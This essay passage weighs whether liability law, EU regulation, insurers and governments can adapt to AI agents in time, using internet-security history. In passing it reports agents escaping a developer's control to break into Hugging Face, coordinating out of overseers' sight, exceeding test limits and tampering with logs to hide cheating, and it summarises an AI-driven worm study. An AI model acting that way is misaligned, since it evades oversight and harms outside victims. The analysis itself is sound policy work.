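Fear of regulation probably mattered least at the start. A week before the memo, the National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002) suggested that policymakers consider making vendors more liable for breaches. But Gates had been working on the programme for months by then. Gonsalves's *Security Quandary* (2002) reported that vendors were "skittish" about liability that February, so the threat may have helped to keep the work going.

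Fear of losing customers is the best-supported explanation, and the worms made that fear real. The timing also fits Anderson's theory, because Microsoft already dominated the desktop market and so had less to gain from shipping first and more to lose from a reputation for carelessness.

### Did it work?

Microsoft's own figures suggest that its server software became more secure. In the first 320 days after each release, it issued 40 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server and 9 for Windows Server 2003. In two years, it issued one bulletin for the new version of IIS, its web server, and that was for a component that was off by default.

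These figures cover only flaws that somebody found and Microsoft announced, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. Microsoft used a different severity scale in 2000, so it had to re-grade the older bulletins. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) answers critics on this point by explaining that it applied the current scale to both products. A change of scale can't easily explain a fall from 40 to 9, but Lipner and Howard themselves thought it premature to draw firm conclusions.

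The later history of Windows worms offers some independent support. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that in 2005 Microsoft was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, almost none of them from computers with Service Pack 2. The service pack included the Blaster patch, so this shows the value of updating more than the value of better code. Big Windows worms became rarer after 2004, but WannaCry still disrupted British hospitals in May 2017 through a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched in March.

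The priority given to security also faded. In 2024 a US government review board examined how Chinese hackers had got into officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service, and called the company's security culture "inadequate". Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to "do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority, which was almost the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

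### Decades of disclaimers

Americans had been proposing a legal remedy since before the web. *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 National Research Council report, has a chapter called *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, which discusses buyers' lack of awareness and considers using regulation and product liability to influence vendors. The report also called for experts to agree on a set of basic security principles, so that buyers would know what to ask for. In a 2002 follow-up, the council found that the country's ability and willingness to deal with the threat had worsened relative to the threat itself, according to eWeek's *Study*.

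Vendors avoided liability through the licence customers accept before using a program. ITPro Today's *Are Security Bugs an Unfair Liability?* pointed out that a driver could sue Dodge over defective steering, but someone who lost files through a software flaw had usually signed away the right to complain. Courts mostly enforced these licences. In *Mortenson v. Timberline*, a building contractor used software with a bug its maker already knew about and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court upheld a licence that limited the contractor's remedy to the price of the software.

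Schneier (2002), in *Should Vendors be Liable for Their Software's Security Flaws?*, argued that companies would take security seriously only when it affected their share price, and that liability was the way to make that happen. Schneier later conceded that vendors would pass on the cost, but argued that customers were already paying for insecurity and might as well pay for repairs. *Avoiding Liability* raises the good objection that large companies can more easily influence the standards that define reasonable care and then comply with them, so liability could protect them from smaller rivals. It is also unclear what a volunteer who gives software away should owe a bank that uses it.

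In March 2023 the Biden administration sided with Schneier in its National Cybersecurity Strategy, which proposed a law to stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract, with protection for those that follow secure development practices. Congress did not pass such a law. In January 2026 the White House also dropped a government-wide rule requiring federal agencies' software suppliers to attest that they follow such practices, and let each agency decide whether to require this.

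### Europe's two laws

The EU has gone further, with one law that regulates products and another that compensates people.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a network. Manufacturers have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines go up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it too difficult to prove. Failing to supply a needed security update can count as a defect, and makers can't use a licence to exclude their liability.

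| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: deadline for national laws, which cover products put on the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the security requirements themselves |

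In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, but that proposal left these dates alone.

The two laws deal with much of what Anderson described. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum level of security that buyers don't have to judge for themselves, and the directive moves some losses back to the manufacturer. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data they don't use for work, so a company that loses a week's business to a worm can't use it to recover the loss.

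### Who pays when an agent does harm?

The market for AI agents has all three problems Anderson identified. Developers are racing one another, customers can't easily tell how well an agent resists prompt injection, and much of the harm can fall on people other than the developer or customer. Which party pays for the harm depends a good deal on who was hurt.

A user who gives an agent a task carries most of the risk. American law on electronic contracts has long let software make binding agreements that no person has reviewed, so a user generally can't return a purchase just because the agent misunderstood. Developers also limit what a user can recover from them. OpenAI's terms for individuals cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and Anthropic's consumer terms are similar. In Europe, the new directive will override such a cap if,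 for example, an agent wipes somebody's family photographs. The directive won't help if the agent wastes their money or forwards their private emails, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own.

Early legal decisions, most of which concern systems simpler than agents, suggest that a business that puts an agent in front of its customers is responsible for what the agent tells them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". Suppliers may be liable as well. The same year a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers, on the theory that Workday was acting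 as the employers' legal agent.

Strangers are in the weakest position, even though they never accepted anyone's terms. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that OpenAI was negligent in letting its agents escape. But American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and most of the cost of investigating a break-in is a loss of that kind. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove carelessness, though, and the developer holds most of the evidence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate directive it had planned to make such claims easier. The duties to report AI incidents don't provide compensation either.

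A website can at least try to keep other people's agents out. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from entering customers' Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

### Will insurers cover it?

Licences and courts have not made developers take responsibility for insecure products. Insurers could, in principle, do so by charging careless developers more, but some are moving to exclude AI claims instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove claims arising from generative AI from general business liability cover. Several large insurers had already asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions.

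In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling specialist insurance that pays out when an AI system performs badly. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests agents against its own security standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Such insurance is a promising answer to Anderson's used-car problem because whoever has to pay the claims has a reason to insist on strict tests, unlike an evaluator who depends on the vendor for fees.

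The main obstacle to insuring AI agents is that many losses may occur at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at the same time. Insurance spreads risk among policyholders who are unlikely to have the same accident on the same day, but many businesses now run their agents on the same few models.

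## Can we assume that institutions will adapt to agents in time?

Insurers, courts and regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. On the internet this was usually soon enough. Worms, false routes and stolen passwords did plenty of damage, but people kept moving their work and money online and were mostly better off for it. Several researchers have argued carefully that institutions will catch up with AI agents in the same way, though most of them attach conditions.

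### Living with insecure computers

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked for many years at Bell Labs, made the boldest case in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010). He noted that people had been announcing a crisis in computer security for 30 years, but the giant disasters they predicted had not happened. The world economy had done well, and he gave much of the credit to computers that were "terribly insecure".

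Odlyzko's explanation is that computers are tied to an older world of laws, banks, paperwork and personal relationships, which slows attackers down. Companies accepted faxed signatures, for example, although these were never secure. A signature was only one step in a deal that also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, so one forgery could rarely do serious harm. Attackers also had little time and money, made mistakes, left traces and usually needed accomplices to launder what they stole. Many weaknesses that experts had long known about were never exploited.

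Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) reprints parts of a later essay in which Odlyzko concludes that the accountants who resisted spending more on security were right. Organisations had left simple protections unused for decades, and nothing terrible had followed. He asks whether any cyberattack had hurt a large population nearly as much as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017.

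This is a strong argument because it rests on what happened rather than on how vulnerable the systems looked. It also allows for disasters, since Odlyzko expects at least one "digital Pearl Harbor" and thinks societies should weigh it against earthquakes, wars and financial crashes.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. A new model can appear overnight, but companies then have to build products with it, and customers have to change how they work. Electricity's productivity benefits appeared nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August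 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Slow adoption would give people time to find problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try an AI system on small tasks before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

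The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thinks AI's dangers are harder to foresee. In their reply of May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that attackers don't have to wait for companies to adopt AI. But they argue that defenders recovered from internet worms by paying for bug reports, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and patching it faster, and that no government had to restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has also been able to download free programs that find vulnerabilities far faster than people can, and these became mainly defensive tools.

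*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers can build them, so society should also work to reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For AI-written scams, criminal penalties might deter scammers, email filters might block the messages, and banks might refund victims. The paper calls the capacity to adapt "resilience".

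In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that the first model with a dangerous ability may be extremely expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Institutions therefore have limited time to adapt, an "adaptation buffer" between when people can see the ability coming and when most attackers can use it. Governments can lengthen this buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or delaying their spread, and should use it to prepare hospitals, power companies and others.

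Odlyzko comes closest to claiming that security will take care of itself. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that adaptation can work if people put enough effort into it, not that it will happen. Toner warns that anyone who comes away from her essay thinking there is plenty of time has misunderstood it, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming".

### What the argument needs

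For the internet's experience to carry over to agents, four things have to be true:

1. Harm arrives gradually, so that small incidents give warning of larger ones.
2. Somebody notices the harm and can find out what caused it.
3. Society can recover from it.
4. The harm prompts an effective response before people's exposure to it has grown too far.

### Does harm arrive gradually?

Institutions have mostly adapted in time so far, but individual attacks have become much faster. In mid-2026 Andy Piazza of Unit 42, the threat research and incident response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thought that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published that September, describes a criminal who used AI agents to break into a company's network and demand a ransom. The agents used more than 50 known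 techniques, and each worked on a different layer of the company's security. They needed less than ten hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. Unit 42 estimated that people would have needed about two weeks.

This is one case, and the two-week estimate comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The agents were about eight times as fast as people if the estimate means two weeks of eight-hour working days, and more than 30 times as fast if it means two weeks around the clock. Even an eightfold speedup matters to defenders, because an intrusion that starts at ten in the evening can be over before the security staff arrive the next morning.

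The attack on Hugging Face was unusual more for its persistence than its speed. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A person could keep up that rate for an hour or so, but not for four days. Most of the attempts failed, but this hardly mattered because the agents could keep trying other approaches until they found several ordinary weaknesses they could combine.

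Odlyzko's argument relied partly on attackers having limited time and patience. A company could leave an obscure internal server unprotected because nobody was likely to look for it, and agents make that much riskier. But the criminal in Unit 42's case still had to negotiate with the victim for money. For now, criminals who use agents still have to collect the ransom and hide where it went, and the police can still catch them at that stage.

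*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying possibility, a worm that uses an AI model to choose its attacks according to the machine it finds. Worms like Slammer exploited vulnerabilities chosen in advance, so patching those vulnerabilities stopped them. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the AI-driven worm had copied itself to an average of 61.8 per cent of the machines after seven days. It also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended.

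The researchers had given the machines common vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't show how far such a worm would get in a well-run company. The worm also spread slowly, from one machine to about 20 in a week. Its infections doubled roughly every day and a half, whereas Slammer's doubled every 8.5 seconds. Defenders would have time to notice a worm like this, but no single patch would stop it.

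*AI is not normal technology*, an essay from May 2026, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. That is a fair reason not to treat a few calm years as proof that the effects will stay gradual, but it isn't evidence that a sudden jump is coming.

### Does anybody notice?

People noticed the Morris worm within hours because infected computers became too slow to use. OpenAI's agents were harder to spot and exchanged messages on an internal server for weeks. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes a conversation about these messages between Toner and the journalist Ezra Klein, who observed that the agents never asked anyone at the company whether they should be coordinating. Toner added that they didn't even send a note about it.

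An attacker would not have sent a note either, but companies expect attackers to hide, so they watch for them. They are less suspicious of software they run themselves. By October, according to Sabin, AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had exceeded the limits of their tests. As far as anyone has reported, most of the affected organisations had noticed nothing. The harm eventually came to light because the developers kept records and later searched them.

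People don't always stop a problem when they notice it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, the paperclip robot goes straight back to the workshop once someone notices a problem. But OpenAI's staff investigated warning signs in June and July and continued the tests. A company that tests hacking agents sees alarming behaviour every day, so it can easily mistake a real problem for part of the test.

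Narayanan and Kapoor explain well when visible harm leads to reform. If a self-driving car crashes, people know whom to blame. Cruise, which put its cars on the road aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo. Social media companies have faced much less pressure, because researchers still disagree about how much harm the products cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

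Institutions will probably adapt much sooner to agent harms that are as easy to notice as a car crash than to those that are hard to notice, as many harms from social media are. A break-in leaves logs, and a developer who finds its own agent responsible can't easily deny it. But an agent that steers its user towards slightly worse deals, or shares a little more of the user's calendar with a supplier than it should, may do so for years without anyone complaining.

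### Can people recover?

Odlyzko puts more weight on recovery than on prevention. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he recommended regular backups that attackers can't easily corrupt, and small backup systems simple enough for engineers to verify completely. Experience with agents is encouraging on this point, since Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and replaced its stolen credentials within days.

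Other losses are harder to reverse. Nobody can recall private emails once a stranger has copied them, and some machines can injure people. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, agreed with Odlyzko about the past but worried that automation, autonomy and physical agency would make computer security "a matter of life and death".

Recovery also depends on the pauses that Odlyzko thought protected everyone. His model was electronic voting with a paper record, which is convenient for voters and still lets officials check the result afterwards. Companies often buy agents to get rid of such pauses. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can agree on a price, sign and pay within a minute, nobody makes the phone call that would have exposed a forged fax.

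Governments and companies can reintroduce pauses. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. A bank could delay large payments that an agent initiates, or a company could require its agents to wait an hour before deleting anything. These measures are cheap and don't require fixing the model, but regulators introduced the circuit breakers only after the crash.

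### Can the response keep up with exposure?

How much delay matters depends on how fast people are coming to rely on agents. Suppose exposure, meaning the number of agents in use and how much each can reach, doubles every d months. If institutions take L months to respond, exposure grows in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

Nobody has measured d for agents, so the following figures are only illustrations:

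| Exposure doubles every | Growth during a 3-month delay | Growth during a 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1,024 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 1.1 times | 5.7 times |

The short delay is roughly the time US agencies took to publish their practices on control incidents after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. The long delay is still shorter than those in internet routing and naming, where repairs have taken decades.

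After a long delay, even a very good remedy may only bring harm back to where it started. If exposure has grown 32-fold and each unit of it is as dangerous as before, harm has also grown 32-fold, and a measure would have to prevent 97 per cent of it to undo the increase. After three months of growth at the same rate, preventing 16 per cent would be enough.

The formula does not account for growth eventually slowing, or for the small improvements people usually make to their defences while they wait for the full remedy. It also treats all exposure as equal, which the internet's history shows is misleading. In the six years before the Morris worm, the number of computers on the internet doubled roughly every nine months, and there was no incident response team. This did little harm because not much depended on those computers. Garfinkel (2018), repeating a point from a 2012 column, suggested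 that security may seem to be getting worse simply because society relies more on computers, so each successful attack reaches further.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their argument would be undermined if adoption moved faster than regulators, but in 2025 they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Each view may be right about different organisations. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it lets software treat patients, but a programmer can give an agent access to a company's code in an afternoon.

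Toner's buffer has been shrinking as well. In 2025 Toner wrote that it often took a couple of years for something first done by a model trained on a world-class cluster to become possible on a laptop. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the models anyone can download were a few months behind the best models at most. These gaps are not quite the same, since many downloadable models are too big for a laptop. A few months is enough time to write guidance and patch some important systems, but far too little to pass a law or replace a hospital's old computers.

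The Hugging Face attack had no buffer, because the model that did most of the damage had never been released. Toner's essay explicitly leaves out the danger that developers lose control of their own systems. Toner writes that people have long experience of dangerous tools falling into the wrong hands, but none of building machines more capable than themselves.

The attack prompted governments to move faster, though most of their response so far is advice. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate supported, such as transparency and auditing. By December, the US had a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI and two sets of guidance on incidents caused by agents.

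### Known remedies, better tools and borrowed institutions

The agents in recent incidents mostly used weaknesses that defenders have known how to fix for decades, which is a good reason not to treat agents as unstoppable. But Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that known measures would also have prevented most of the damaging attacks of earlier decades, and organisations still didn't take them. They could go without them because attackers were busy elsewhere. Michael Morgenstern, a security consultant whom Sabin interviewed, agreed that the attacks are old, "but now a single person with AI can run them at scale".

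Defenders can use AI too, and they can examine their own source code and internal systems, which most attackers can't. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this access to favour defenders, as it did with earlier tools for finding vulnerabilities. Hugging Face used AI to detect its intruders and to analyse the attack. But in August 2026 the newsletter Stratechery argued that agents are more useful for attacking infrastructure than for defending it, because a defender's first duty is not to break anything.

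The PHP emergency supports both arguments. AI helped defenders find the vulnerability early, but a fix that would not break existing websites took ten weeks, and an attacker does not need to be so careful. AI will probably help defenders most where they can test a change automatically and install it immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are most at risk, and these organisations are the least able to do either.

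The best argument for optimism is that governments no longer have to invent these institutions. Disclosure deadlines were settled only after decades of argument, but a government that wants deadlines or a response team for agents can copy existing ones. Congress passed its incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure 34 years after the Morris worm, whereas California's law on reporting AI incidents took effect six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

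Governments can copy an institution more easily than the trust and authority that make it work. They can also copy its mistakes, as US agencies did when they relied on voluntary reporting in the October practices. The California law was well timed, but it may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

### How good is the comparison?

The internet is a single case, and we know how it turned out. Suppose there had been a 2 per cent chance each year of a computer disaster on the scale of Hurricane Maria. The chance of avoiding one for the 38 years since the Morris worm would be:

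0.98³⁸ ≈ 0.46

So even with a risk that most people would find alarming, the world would have avoided such a disaster nearly half the time. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one falls to about 14 per cent. The internet's record is therefore decent evidence against a very high risk, but we can't use it to tell a small risk from a moderate one. It also doesn't show how well institutions would have coped if a disaster had happened.

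The internet is also a more favorable example than social media or cars. Social media gives reason to expect that regulators will arrive late, and car manufacturers had no responsibility for safety in the early decades. Narayanan and Kapoor bring up both cases themselves, and expect some uses of AI to turn out like social media.

Adapting to agents is harder than adapting to the early internet was, partly because agents' early mistakes can do more damage. The Morris worm mostly hit universities and laboratories, whose staff could disconnect for a few days. Agents will work on a network that already carries banking, medicine and government. The internet's institutions could learn from minor accidents, and there may be fewer of those this time.

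Agents can also cause harm without an attacker, so many of the things that limit crime don't apply. The agent that probed a Canadian website while looking for old divorce records had no stolen money to launder and no accomplices who might inform on it, and the threat of prison could not deter it. Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that only well-resourced adversaries with ample time to prepare could launch massive attacks, and that governments deal with them partly through deterrence. Deterrence can still work on an agent's developer, but only if developers expect to pay for damage caused by their carelessness.

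When no attacker is behind an agent's misbehavior, the problem can also be easier to fix. A criminal gang changes its methods when defenders catch on and destroys the evidence if it can. A developer usually wants to stop the misbehavior, can search the records and can train the next model to behave better. Agents may interfere with this, as some of OpenAI's did when they tampered with logs to hide their cheating. Keeping many logs that programs can add to but not change, as Odlyzko advised in 2010, would help.

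The most important difference from the early internet is that a few companies control most of the leading models, which could both help and hinder adaptation. Routing security needed tens of thousands of networks to act, and many still haven't. Each of the main AI developers can change a hosted model for every customer overnight. If these companies agreed to report incidents, or to make their agents identify themselves to websites, most of the agents in use could comply within weeks. The agreement would not reach criminals who run a downloadable model, like the one Guan and colleagues' worm used, on their own machines.

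But when many products rely on the same model, one weakness can affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. A bad update to a popular model could make thousands of companies' agents fail at once, including agents that some of them use for defence. Gradual adaptation depends on learning from small failures before large ones happen. That is reasonable to expect for scams, careless purchases and clumsy break-ins, which happen often and mostly to one victim at a time. A failure of a shared model might have no smaller version to learn from, so companies would need separate backups and a way to work without their agents in place beforehand.
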